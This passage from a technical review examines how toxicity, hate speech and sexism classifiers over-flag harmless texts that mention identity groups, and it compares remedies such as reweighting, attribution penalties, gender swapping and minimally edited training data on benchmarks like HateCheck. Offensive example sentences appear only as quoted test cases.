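Zhang and colleagues object that finding and labelling suitable texts is expensive. That seems overstated for Wikipedia, where the articles were free and needed almost no labelling, but many platforms have no such source. They instead reweight the existing comments, multiplying each comment's loss by the overall share of its label divided by the share of that label among comments with the same identity term. A harmless comment with "gay" then counts 0.904/0.426, or 2.1 times, and a toxic one 0.096/0.574, or 0.17 times. This brings the weighted toxic share for "gay" to 9.6% without any new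 text. On three datasets, reweighting reduced bias about as well as adding or altering data. However, it cannot add variety, so the same 370 or so harmless comments still have to represent all harmless comments that use the word.

### What template sentences leave out

Every template sentence makes a single point and has an obvious label, but real commenters quote each other, joke, argue and misspell. The test also uses every term equally often, while people write "gay" far more often than "Taoist", so it can't show how many real comments a classifier wrongly flags.

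The measured bias also depends on how the templates are worded. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) took five templates from a later version of Jigsaw's test and wrote 43 rewordings with much the same meaning, such as "can be described as a" for "is a". They ran both sets through a RoBERTa classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. With the new wording, FPED fell from 7.69 to 5.78 and FNED rose from 1.22 to 2.77.

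Rewording therefore lowered FPED by 25%, nearly as much as the added data had. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Dixon's team compared all its models on the same sentences. But the improvement might have been larger or smaller on different sentences. In the later version of the test, one pattern ("[name] is a [adjective] [identity term]") accounts for about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences, so the totals mostly reflect that pattern.

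A toxicity score should sometimes change when the identity term changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is arguably an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. The templates exclude such cases by design, so they cannot be used to test whether a debiased classifier still catches them.

### The case against pinned AUC

The inventors of pinned AUC later advised against using it on real comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) show that it depends on the share of a group's test texts that are toxic. If we delete half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the example above, two thirds of the remaining sentences with that word are toxic. The classifier is unchanged, but its pinned AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.83 because it has fewer harmless sentences to rank wrongly.

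When they made the same deletion in the template test, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. The original template results remain valid because half of the sentences for each term were toxic. On real comments, though, pinned AUC would understate the bias against "gay" because so many comments with the word are toxic. They recommend the separate AUCs from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), one of which compares harmless comments about a group only with toxic comments from the rest of the data.

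### Subjectivity as a further signal

Balancing weakens the link between an identity term and the label. In *SS-BERT*, Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021) wanted to keep the term as evidence and also use subjectivity, the degree to which a comment expresses opinion rather than fact. They had found that, among comments with identity terms, the harmless ones BERT wrongly flagged were generally less subjective than the toxic ones it correctly flagged. The longer journal version, *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification* (2022), illustrates why the term matters: "women cannot drive" can be sexist, while "children cannot drive" is common sense.

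SS-BERT adds one extra token (a unit of BERT's input) to the end of each comment. All 768 numbers that represent this token equal the comment's subjectivity score, which runs from 0 to 1. BERT uses the token only if the comment contains one of 25 listed identity terms. The first version used scores from TextBlob, a program that averages dictionary scores for individual words. The journal version also tested a score based on how little a comment resembles the opening of the Wikipedia article on the identity term.

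On Wikipedia comments, ordinary BERT averaged 750 false positives and 168 false negatives. With TextBlob scores the averages were 738 and 170, and with the article-based scores they were 608 and 176. The drop in false positives with the article-based scores seems worth the few extra false negatives, but the counts cover all comments, not just those with identity terms.

On the Founta tweets, false positives fell from 227 to 134 with the article-based scores, but the extra token probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Only 4.22% of the tweets contain a listed term, or about 180 of the roughly 4,200 in the test set, and BERT would have had to wrongly flag more than half of those for the token to account for the full difference. The new classifier was probably also less likely to flag tweets in general, since its false negatives rose from 78 to 101.

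SS-BERT also makes mistakes on identity terms missing from its list of 25, which lacks "Asian", "Chinese", "African", "liberal" and "girls". It wrongly flagged a comment about a woman who showed no mercy to African poachers, and a tweet complaining that the girls on *My Kitchen Rules* weren't there for the cooking. It missed a comment equating liberals with rapists. Zhao and colleagues suggest improving the list, but only 6% of the Wikipedia comments contain a term from the current one. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposes a method that needs no list.

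The subjectivity scores also cause errors. TextBlob gives unknown words a score of 0, so misspellings make a comment look more factual. Zhao and colleagues report that a comment hoping an event would not cause hatred of Muslims scored 0.9, and SS-BERT flagged it. SS-BERT did not flag "No wonder this races achieve nothing", which scored 0.

### Balanced data since then

Developers still add balanced data, often in a different form. Jigsaw used the original remedy and a related technique on a later version of Perspective. Borkan and colleagues measured a pinned AUC for "gay" of 0.96 on the balanced templates, up from 0.87.

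A common variant swaps the identity terms in existing training texts. Google describes the procedure in *ShieldGemma* (2024), a report on its moderation models. A language model replaces a term such as "Japanese" with another from the same category, people remove the bad results, and the new text keeps the old label. That label may be wrong after a swap in a sentence like "That's so gay", which is presumably one reason people check the results.

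Swapped copies may work better as part of the training objective than as extra examples. Garg, Perot and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grows with the difference between the scores of a text and its swapped copy. They report that this made the classifier more consistent without harming its overall performance, and that replacing every identity term with the same placeholder did too. They don't report the same success for simply adding the copies to the training data.

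*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found that training on swapped texts made a Dutch classifier fairer overall, but less consistent on toxic texts. Swaps written by a language model did not help, although they were in better Dutch than the others.

Other researchers balance the data without writing new sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava use a program to find the cues that a classifier relies on. For every label, they then draw equal numbers of existing comments with and without each cue, and retrain on those. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) tests adding generated lists of 768 numbers, each representing a text, to toxicity data.

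Balancing the training data has helped less when the cue is a dialect rather than particular words. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), a classifier trained on a rebalanced dataset still wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, and the gap was about as large as before.

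## Group names in hate speech classifiers tested on news articles

Hate speech usually means abuse that targets people for belonging to a protected group, so "I hate Muslims" is hate speech and "I hate oranges" is not. A classifier that ignored the word "Muslims" could not distinguish the two. Group names are harder to handle in a hate speech classifier than in a general toxicity classifier because the same word can be a shortcut in one sentence and real evidence in another. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to stop classifiers from flagging harmless mentions of a group without making them miss attacks on it.

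### The news test

The classifiers were trained on texts from two sites where hate speech is common. One set contained 24,353 randomly sampled posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, and 2,027 of them were hateful. Like the Wikipedia comments, these posts were not chosen by keyword. The other set contained 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 1,059 of them were hateful.

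The researchers first trained a logistic regression on word counts. From its most heavily weighted words, they picked 25 group names, including "muslim", "jews", "black", "women", "mexican" and "homosexual". They then collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these names in equal proportions. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech except where it quoted somebody, so any article that a classifier flagged would be a false positive.

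The word-count model got 75.6% of the articles right and wrongly flagged the other 3,050 or so. BERT did little better, at 77.8%, although it can take a word's context into account. One sentence BERT flagged was about ethnic hatred among black Africans.

Kennedy and colleagues tested how much the names mattered by removing random subsets of them from the word-count model, from none to all 25. Removing all 25 raised accuracy on the news articles from 75.6% to 89.7%, so the false positive rate fell from 24.4% to 10.3%. But the model's F1 score for hate speech on Gab fell from 59.6 to 53.4. The same trade-off appeared on Stormfront, where the researchers used ten names and 5,000 articles. Accuracy on the news rose from 66.8% to 81.3%, and F1 fell from 45.2 to 43.9.

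Group names account for more than half of the false positives on the Gab model's news test, and the remaining 10% must come from other words. News accuracy alone doesn't show that a classifier works, because one that never flagged anything would score 100%, so it has to be read alongside the F1 score.

### Sampling and occlusion

Logistic regression has one weight per word, so anyone can look up how much it relies on "muslim". BERT has no such weight, but an attribution score can estimate how much the word contributed to a decision. There are many ways to compute attribution scores.

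The simplest way to measure how much a classifier relies on a word is occlusion, which masks the word and measures how far the output changes. But the change depends on the neighbouring words. In "Muslims disgust me", masking "Muslims" should change the output of a good hate speech classifier, because the remaining words no longer attack a group.

Sampling and occlusion (SOC), the method that Kennedy and colleagues used, tries to isolate what the word contributes regardless of its neighbours. A language model proposes other words to go around the phrase, and the method masks the phrase in each version and averages the changes:

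φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x∖p)]

For a text x, s(x) is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate", x∖p is the same text with phrase p masked, and E is the average over the sampled surroundings. Sampling changes only the words within a fixed distance of the phrase.

Suppose that masking "Muslims" in "Muslims disgust me" lowers the score from 4 to 1. Plain occlusion gives the word an attribution of 3. SOC might sample "Muslims live nearby", "Muslims invited me" and "Muslims annoy everyone". If masking the word lowers the scores of these three sentences by 1, 1 and 2.5, its attribution is 1.5. (The numbers are invented.)

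Kennedy and colleagues averaged each word's SOC scores over the Gab test posts. Nearly half of the 20 highest-scoring words for BERT were slurs, but the list also included "jews", "islam", "mosques", "mexican" and "muslim".

### A penalty on the attribution

Since SOC scores depend on the classifier's weights in a differentiable way, training can push them down just as it pushes down the ordinary loss. The researchers added a penalty for every listed group name in a text:

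L = L′ + α Σ [φ(w)]²

L′ is the usual classification loss, the sum is over the words w in the text that are on the list of names, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With the attribution of 1.5 above, the penalty is 0.225 if α is 0.1 and 2.25 if α is 1. Because the attribution is squared, a name that makes a text look less hateful also adds to the penalty, so training pushes attributions towards zero whether they are positive or negative.

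The obvious alternative is to delete the listed names from all training and test texts. Kennedy and colleagues compared the two approaches and also tried a penalty on plain occlusion scores. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Model | F1 on Gab | News accuracy after training on Gab | F1 on Stormfront | News accuracy after training on Stormfront |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
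| BERT, names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| BERT, occlusion penalty (α = 0.1) | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| BERT, SOC penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| BERT, SOC penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

On Gab, deleting the names gave nearly the same news accuracy as applying the stronger SOC penalty, so the F1 scores can be compared directly. F1 was 3.2 points higher with the penalty because recall was higher. The classifier caught 69.4% of the 372 hateful test posts with the penalty and 60.1% with the names deleted, a difference of about 35 posts.

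The weaker penalty has the best F1, but it beats ordinary BERT by only 1.6 points, and BERT's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.1. The 12-point improvement on news articles with the stronger penalty is too large to be due to chance.

The stronger penalty more than halved BERT's false positive rate on newspaper articles, from 22% to 10%, but seems to have raised it on Gab, the platform where the posts came from. Calculated from average precision and recall, the number of harmless Gab test posts wrongly flagged, out of 1,214, was roughly 107 for ordinary BERT, 143 with the stronger penalty and 109 with the weaker one. A moderator on Gab would probably prefer the weaker setting.

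BERT trained on Stormfront already classified 92% of the news articles correctly, leaving little room for improvement. Deleting the ten group names barely changed that accuracy, which suggests that the model's remaining errors had other causes.

In the table, plain occlusion gives results similar to deleting the group names. This makes sense because plain occlusion penalizes the classifier when masking "Muslims" changes its output for the sentence at hand, so the classifier can hardly use the word even where it matters. SOC averages the effect of masking over different surrounding words, which are mostly harmless, so a classifier can keep its penalty low and still react to "Muslims" next to "disgust".

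The SOC penalty adds a modest amount of training time. One pass through the Gab data took about 20 minutes with it and 5 without it. How well the benefit transfers between datasets is less clear. With the stronger penalty, F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab, but fell from 42.8 to 39.2 for those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront.

The penalty also changed which words mattered most. "Muslim" dropped 1,855 places in the ranking, while "infection", "poisoned" and "rotting" rose into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues see this as a sign that the classifier had learned to recognise dehumanising language. That seems right for these words, but "stayed", "ought" and "alive", which have no obvious connection to hate, also rose into the top 20.

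The word list is a more serious limitation. The researchers penalised 25 group names and then tested on articles selected for the same 25 names. The list omits immigrants, Asians and disabled people, so the results can't show whether the classifier still flags articles about them. Taking the names from the weights of a simple model takes little computation and finds the names that matter most in the data at hand. But a rare name won't get a large weight there and may still cause BERT to make errors.

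### Necessity and sufficiency

A single attribution score mixes a word's necessity with its sufficiency, which Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) separate in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A word is necessary to the extent that replacing it changes the classifier's prediction, and sufficient to the extent that the word alone produces that prediction, whatever surrounds it. In their example, "I hate women", a good hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is harmless, and low sufficiency, because most sentences that mention women are harmless too.

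For a word a in a text that the classifier f has labelled y (here, hateful), the definitions are:

Necessity = P( f(c with a replaced) = y′ | c contains a and f(c) = y )

Sufficiency = P( f(c with a inserted) = y | c lacks a and f(c) = y′ )

Here, c stands for texts similar to the original, and y′ is the opposite label. To estimate necessity, Balkır and colleagues replace the word, sometimes together with others, and count how often the predicted label changes. To estimate sufficiency, they keep the word, replace other parts of the sentence, and count how often the label stays the same. They use about 100 altered sentences per word on average.

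The replacements come from a language model that the researchers trained only on harmless texts. A model also trained on hateful texts might well fill the gap in "___ women" with something hateful, and the classifier would correctly flag the result. "Women" would then seem sufficient to trigger the flag, even though the new words had caused it.

In these terms, deleting the group names brings both quantities to zero, whereas the SOC penalty aims mainly at sufficiency.

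### HateCheck

Balkır and colleagues tested their scores with HateCheck, a suite of short English test cases released in 2021. Its developers reviewed earlier research and interviewed people from civil society organisations to decide what a hate speech classifier should be able to do. From this they created 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of hateful or harmless statement, and had annotators confirm the labels.

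Of the 3,728 cases, 2,563 are hateful. Most cases come from templates filled with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The hateful cases include threats, dehumanising statements, and insults with altered spelling. The harmless ones are less predictable than the templates in Dixon's toxicity test. Besides neutral and positive statements about groups, they include slurs that a group has reclaimed, hate speech quoted by people objecting to it, and abuse that isn't aimed at a protected group ("I really can't stand cauliflower").

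HateCheck's developers ran the test suite on BERT classifiers and two commercial services. The systems' weaknesses differed by group, and *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services, lists women, people with disabilities and immigrants among those affected. Researchers have since used HateCheck to test many other systems, including sexism detectors trained on minimal edits.

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, once with labels for hate speech and once with labels for abuse in general. They computed sufficiency only on openly hateful sentences. They then measured how often each classifier flagged HateCheck's 45 neutral and positive statements about each group.

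| Training data and label | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless statements about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless statements about Muslims flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
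| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

Five of the six classifiers, including both trained on the Founta tweets, flagged at least 35 of the 45 harmless statements about Muslims. The Founta dataset's most predictive words were real insults, which had made it look less flawed than the others, so a list of the ten most predictive words evidently doesn't reveal every problem.

Sufficiency on hateful sentences predicts these false positives well, although the comparison uses only twelve pairs of numbers. The measure could be useful because a developer can compute it without collecting harmless texts about the group.

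Necessity shows how much a classifier's prediction depends on who or what the target is. For the classifier trained on the Founta abuse labels, the necessity of "women" was 0.54, and it flagged 37% of the statements abusing objects. For the one trained on the Vidgen hate labels, the necessity was 0.96, and it flagged none. But the Vidgen classifier also flagged 82% of the harmless statements about Muslims. It had learned that hate speech needs a target group, but it often treated the group's name as enough.

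### When attribution methods disagree

SHAP and LIME are widely used attribution methods that give each word a single score. SHAP averages a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words, and LIME masks words at random and fits a simple linear model to the results. When Balkır and colleagues applied both to the same six classifiers, neither method reliably identified the ones that often flagged harmless statements. SHAP gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless statements about Muslims and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. LIME gave the word a score of about zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78% of those statements.

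In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely four methods agree on which words matter most. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the two methods that agreed most scored about 0.45. LIME's agreement with the other three was near zero or negative. The researchers attribute this to LIME scoring whole words, while the others can score parts of words.

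A training penalty guarantees only that the word gets a low score from the explanation method used in the penalty. The classifier may still rely on the word. The best part of Kennedy's study is that it tested for this separately, by checking the classifier's behaviour on the news articles.

A classifier can also do well on measures of its output and still rely on group names. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a public toxicity classifier used sentiment in the same way for every group. The developer had already trained the classifier to reduce false positives on group names. The classifier gave "I saw these people." a 1% probability of being toxic. Adding "They are terrible." raised this to 56%, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 1%, which is the desired behavior.

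To check this systematically, the researchers represented each level of sentiment as a direction in the classifier's internal numbers. They then shifted the internal numbers for 1,000 random tweets in that direction and counted how many tweets got a higher toxicity score. For sentences about "these people", negative sentiment raised the scores and positive sentiment did not. For sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, even very positive sentiment raised them. The classifier made the opposite error for disabled people, where even very negative sentiment had no effect.

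This evidence is weaker than a count of false positives, because a higher score doesn't necessarily get a comment flagged, and the effect of a tiny change is a poor guide to how much the score would rise in a real comment. It does suggest that the group names still had more effect on the score than what people were saying about the groups.

### Training on the words that people highlight

Kennedy's penalty reduces a classifier's reliance on certain words. Other researchers have tried to train classifiers to rely on the words that justify a label. This requires a dataset such as HateXplain, which has about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab in which annotators highlighted those words.

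Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, penalised BERT when its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, differed from human highlights. The overlap between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. False positives hardly improved, as the AUC that compares harmless posts about a group with toxic posts that mention no group rose only from 0.709 to 0.718. The AUC for separating toxic from harmless posts within the groups fell from 0.762 to 0.714. Missed abuse clearly improved, as the AUC that compares toxic posts about a group with harmless posts that mention no group rose from 0.757 to 0.835.

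This is probably because the penalty applied only to posts labelled as offensive or hateful. Annotators may well correctly highlight the word "Muslims" in a hateful post about Muslims, since it identifies the target. The penalty then trains the classifier to attend to the word in hateful posts, but doesn't train its attention in harmless ones. Qureshi and colleagues restricted their penalty in the same way. Their classifiers' accuracy on HateXplain rose by at most two percentage points, and they did not report false positives for groups.

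HateXplain's annotators also disagree about which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agreement of 0.49 between them (Krippendorff's alpha). A majority vote turns their highlights into a single target and discards the minority's reasons.

### Newer models on HateCheck

Large language models can classify posts from a written instruction, without training on labelled posts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four of them on HateCheck in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) between 95.3% and 96.6%.

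The classifiers rarely flagged harmless statements just for naming a group. GLM's false positive rate was highest for Black people, at 10.4%, and at most 3.6% for the other groups. The 10.4% is partly an effect of the test, because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these made up 8 of GLM's 13 errors on statements about Black people. When Wang and Song restricted the comparison to templates that exist for all seven groups, GLM's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, and most other gaps disappeared. Wrongly flagging a reclaimed slur still silences somebody, but the slur causes the error rather than the neutral group name.

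Missed hate speech was a bigger problem. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than statements about other groups built from the same templates, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Wang and Song note that BERT classifiers showed the same weakness in 2021, making errors about twice as often on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

The models also had to give reasons. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Its reasons showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its decision, but the difference in verdicts doesn't depend on those reasons.

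HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding it to the instruction made no statistically clear difference for women. Adding the definition raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The four models also tend to label any vicious abuse as hate speech. All four misclassified the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse that targeted no protected group, such as "You are human garbage." Balkır's low necessity scores had pointed to the same fault in classifiers trained on general abuse. The fault doesn't matter to a platform that wants to remove such posts anyway, but it will give researchers an inaccurate count of hate speech.

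High scores on HateCheck may be inflated, because the cases have been public since 2021 and newer models may have seen them in training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found in *Checking HateCheck* that fine-tuning a classifier on HateCheck cases made it worse on ordinary hate speech data, a sign that it had adapted to the style of the test.

Results also differ widely between systems. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran several moderation systems on the suite in *Classification is a RAG problem*, which also presents a system of their own. When only its hate categories are counted, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless cases and missed no hateful ones. Perspective, scored on "identity attack", wrongly flagged 249 harmless cases and missed 482 hateful ones.

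Perspective also has trouble with group names in text written by language models. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome".

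## Words for women in sexism and misogyny detectors

Words such as "woman", "girl" and "wife" are even harder to handle in a sexism detector than group names are in a general hate speech classifier, because almost all the text the detector should flag is about women, and so is much of the text it shouldn't. Park, Shin and Fung report in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* that a classifier trained on an existing dataset labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist, probably because of the word "woman".

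### Swapping genders in the training data

To measure the problem, Park and colleagues generated 576 pairs of sentences from templates, some offensive and some harmless. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the gender they mention, as in "I hate women" and "I hate men". They trained three kinds of neural network on about 18,000 tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy, a third of them labelled sexist.

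They scored the networks with the equality differences that Dixon and colleagues had introduced for toxicity. With only two groups of equal size, the false positive measure reduces to a subtraction:

FPED = |FPR_women − FPR_men|

For example, if a classifier flags 50% of the harmless sentences about women and 24% of those about men, the overall rate is 37%. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 13 points, and the two differences add up to the gap of 26 points.

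All three networks flagged harmless sentences about women more often than harmless sentences about men. With one standard set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words, learned beforehand from a large body of text), the gap was between 25 and 31 percentage points. The networks also missed more of the offensive sentences about men, and this false negative gap was about as large. It is less clearly a fault, because the test counts "I hate men" as abuse, but a developer who only wants to find sexism against women wouldn't mind missing it. When the researchers trained the same networks on the Founta tweets, neither gap exceeded 5 points.

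Park and colleagues tried three remedies on the sexist tweets, separately and together. One was to use word vectors from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. Another was gender swapping, which adds copies of the training tweets with male and female words exchanged. The third was to train the network on the larger Founta dataset first and on the sexist tweets afterwards. These are the results for a GRU, a network that reads a text word by word, with the gaps in percentage points:

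| Remedy | AUC, real tweets | AUC, template sentences | False positive gap | False negative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 25.4 | 30.1 |
| Debiased vectors | 0.882 | 0.658 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Gender swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Pre-training on Founta | 0.874 | 0.761 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Debiased vectors and swapping | 0.873 | 0.667 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.854 | 5.9 | 8.1 |

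Debiased word vectors alone barely changed this network's false positive gap, and they widened another network's gap from 26 points to 34. The tweets still link "woman" to the label, however the word is represented. Gender swapping cut this network's gap from 25 points to 4 and lowered AUC on real tweets by less than one point. It left a gap of about 10 points in the other two networks.

Park and colleagues call debiased vectors plus swapping the most effective combination. That is true for reducing the gap between women and men, but when the network compared an offensive template sentence with a harmless one, it still scored the harmless one as more offensive in a third of the pairs. Suppose that "women" occurs in 300 sexist tweets and 100 harmless ones, and "men" in 100 of each. After swapping, each word occurs in 400 sexist tweets and 200 harmless ones. The two words are now equally strong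 evidence of sexism, but two thirds of the tweets with either word are sexist, compared with one third of the whole dataset. The classifier may keep flagging "You are a good woman" and start flagging "You are a good man".

Pre-training improved the ranking more, presumably because the network had already learned from thousands of real insults and could rely on those. Applying all three remedies raised AUC on the template sentences from 0.633 to 0.854 but lowered performance on real tweets by 3.3 points. Some of that drop may not mean the classifier got worse, since the test tweets come from the same skewed collection and using the shortcut raises scores on them.

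### Harmless sentences about women

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, compared words for women with one another rather than with words for men. They took synonyms of "woman" from a thesaurus, added the plurals and dropped any that were very rare in the training data. They put the remaining 12 terms into 1,464 template sentences, half of them misogynous (such as "hit ___") and half not (such as "appreciate ___").

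Their classifier, trained on 4,000 tweets from a 2018 competition, reached 72% accuracy on that dataset, the highest at the time. On the template sentences its AUC was only 0.634. The researchers then applied Dixon's remedy, adding harmless tweets that contained the over-represented terms. As a control, they added the same number of random tweets. Both sets of added tweets came from the Waseem and Hovy dataset.

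| Model | AUC, real tweets | AUC, template sentences | FPED | FNED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.5 | 20.6 |
| Balanced tweets added, matched for length | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| Random tweets added, matched for length | 0.714 | 0.638 | 12.2 | 26.9 |

The balanced tweets halved the unevenness in false positives across terms, but random tweets achieved about 60% of the same reduction. In Dixon's experiment, random texts had not helped at all. A likely reason for the difference is that Dixon's team set a new threshold for each model, while Nozza and colleagues flagged everything above 0.5. Extra harmless tweets lower a classifier's scores, so fewer sentences pass a fixed threshold and the differences between terms shrink too. Consistent with this explanation, false negative rates rose after the additions, and the AUC on the template sentences, which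 doesn't depend on a threshold, improved by only one point. The balanced tweets did have one clear advantage, because they made the misses more even across terms, while the random tweets made them less even.

In *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks*, Kalra and Zubiaga (2021) trained a BERT-based classifier on data from EXIST, a 2021 competition on sexism detection, and tested it on 2,208 posts from Twitter and Gab. The classifier wrongly flagged 31% of all non-sexist posts, and 43% of the 386 non-sexist posts that contained "woman", "women", "girl", "lady" or "female". These figures imply a rate of about 24% for the other non-sexist posts.

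The classifier did far worse on non-sexist posts containing a word that begins with "feminis-". There were only 23 of these, and it flagged 22 as sexist. In the test data, 86% of all posts with such a word had the label "sexist", and the classifier gave that label to 97%. Some of the labels are doubtful, though. Kalra and Zubiaga thought the "sexist" label was wrong for one post, which expressed support for radical feminism with reservations.

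### Household words

Researchers often give examples of sexist language that mention kitchens or wives, such as the hashtag #getbacktokitchen, but they seem to have published few, if any, error rates for harmless texts that contain "kitchen" or "housework".

The closest test is in Italian and covers family members. *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020) describes a competition in which misogyny detectors classified 1,908 template sentences about women, including wives and girlfriends. Most systems made mistakes on unusual targets. About 39% of predictions for "nonna" (grandmother) were wrong, counting both false positives and missed insults, and the misclassified sentences included "nonne belle" ("beautiful grandmothers"). These errors probably occurred because the word was rare in the training tweets, rather than because the systems linked it strongly to misogyny.

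Jigsaw won this part of the competition with a score of 0.882, compared with 0.602 for the organisers' baseline. It trained its model further on sentences from the Italian Wikipedia that contained some of the test's identity terms, and labelled these sentences harmless. This is Dixon's method, with the advantage that Jigsaw knew which words the test would use. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* uses both the Italian test sentences and Nozza's English ones to evaluate a method that needs no list of identity terms.

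A method that doesn't need a list of identity terms would be useful for household words, because such a list is unlikely to include "kitchen". Gender swapping doesn't help, because it turns a tweet telling a woman to get back in the kitchen into one telling a man to do so, and "kitchen" predicts the label as well as before. It is also hard to guess whether a classifier will treat a household word as evidence for or against sexism. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, the many harmless complaints about a cooking show could easily make cooking words evidence against sexism.

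### Editing sexist sentences until they are harmless

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2021), the GESIS team that collected the "call me sexist, but" tweets, wanted classifiers to learn what makes a sentence sexist. In *Call me sexist, but*, they took 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires on sexist attitudes. Of these, 536 express a sexist view, such as "Men are better leaders than women", and 228 express the opposite.

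From these statements, the researchers derived four kinds of sexist content and added a category for sexist phrasing. Crowdworkers then used the scheme to relabel samples of older datasets. They judged only 278 of 678 tweets from Waseem and Hovy's sexist class to be sexist. Many of the others were just rude, including attacks on Kat, the cooking show contestant. Her name had been one of the strongest signs of sexism in Waseem and Hovy's classifier. With the new labels, a logistic regression associated her name with tweets that were not sexist.

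The team also tried a rule that flags every text containing a gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress". With the older labels, this rule reached a macro F1 of 0.73 out of 1. A classifier can evidently get a respectable score on such data without learning anything about sexism.

Next, crowdworkers edited the sexist texts, changing as little as possible, until they were harmless but still made sense. They could turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into a harmless sentence by deleting "not", or by replacing "smart" with "tall". They produced about 2,200 edits of 1,303 texts. Other workers checked the edits, and the team discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

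Classifiers trained in the ordinary way did poorly on these minimal edits. A logistic regression scored about 0.90 on the original tweets, but less than 0.70 when edits replaced the harmless tweets in the test set. Samory and colleagues then replaced half of the harmless training texts with edits, keeping the total the same. Classifiers trained on this mixture did at least as well on the edited test set as on the original one. They also caught 1% to 10% more of the original sexist texts, depending on the dataset.

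The questionnaire statements remained hard to classify. BERT trained on all the sources together scored 0.60 on them without edits and 0.63 with edits. Even classifiers trained on other questionnaire statements reached only 0.72, so differences in style between tweets and questionnaires don't explain all of the difficulty.

### More sexism caught, more harmless texts flagged

Several of the same researchers later checked how the edits affected false positives. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained one version of BERT on the original texts alone and another on a mixture in which a quarter of the texts were harmless edits. They tested both versions on EXIST posts that contain gendered words, on the HateCheck cases about women, and on held-out texts from the training source that contain gendered words.

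| Test texts | Training data | Macro F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
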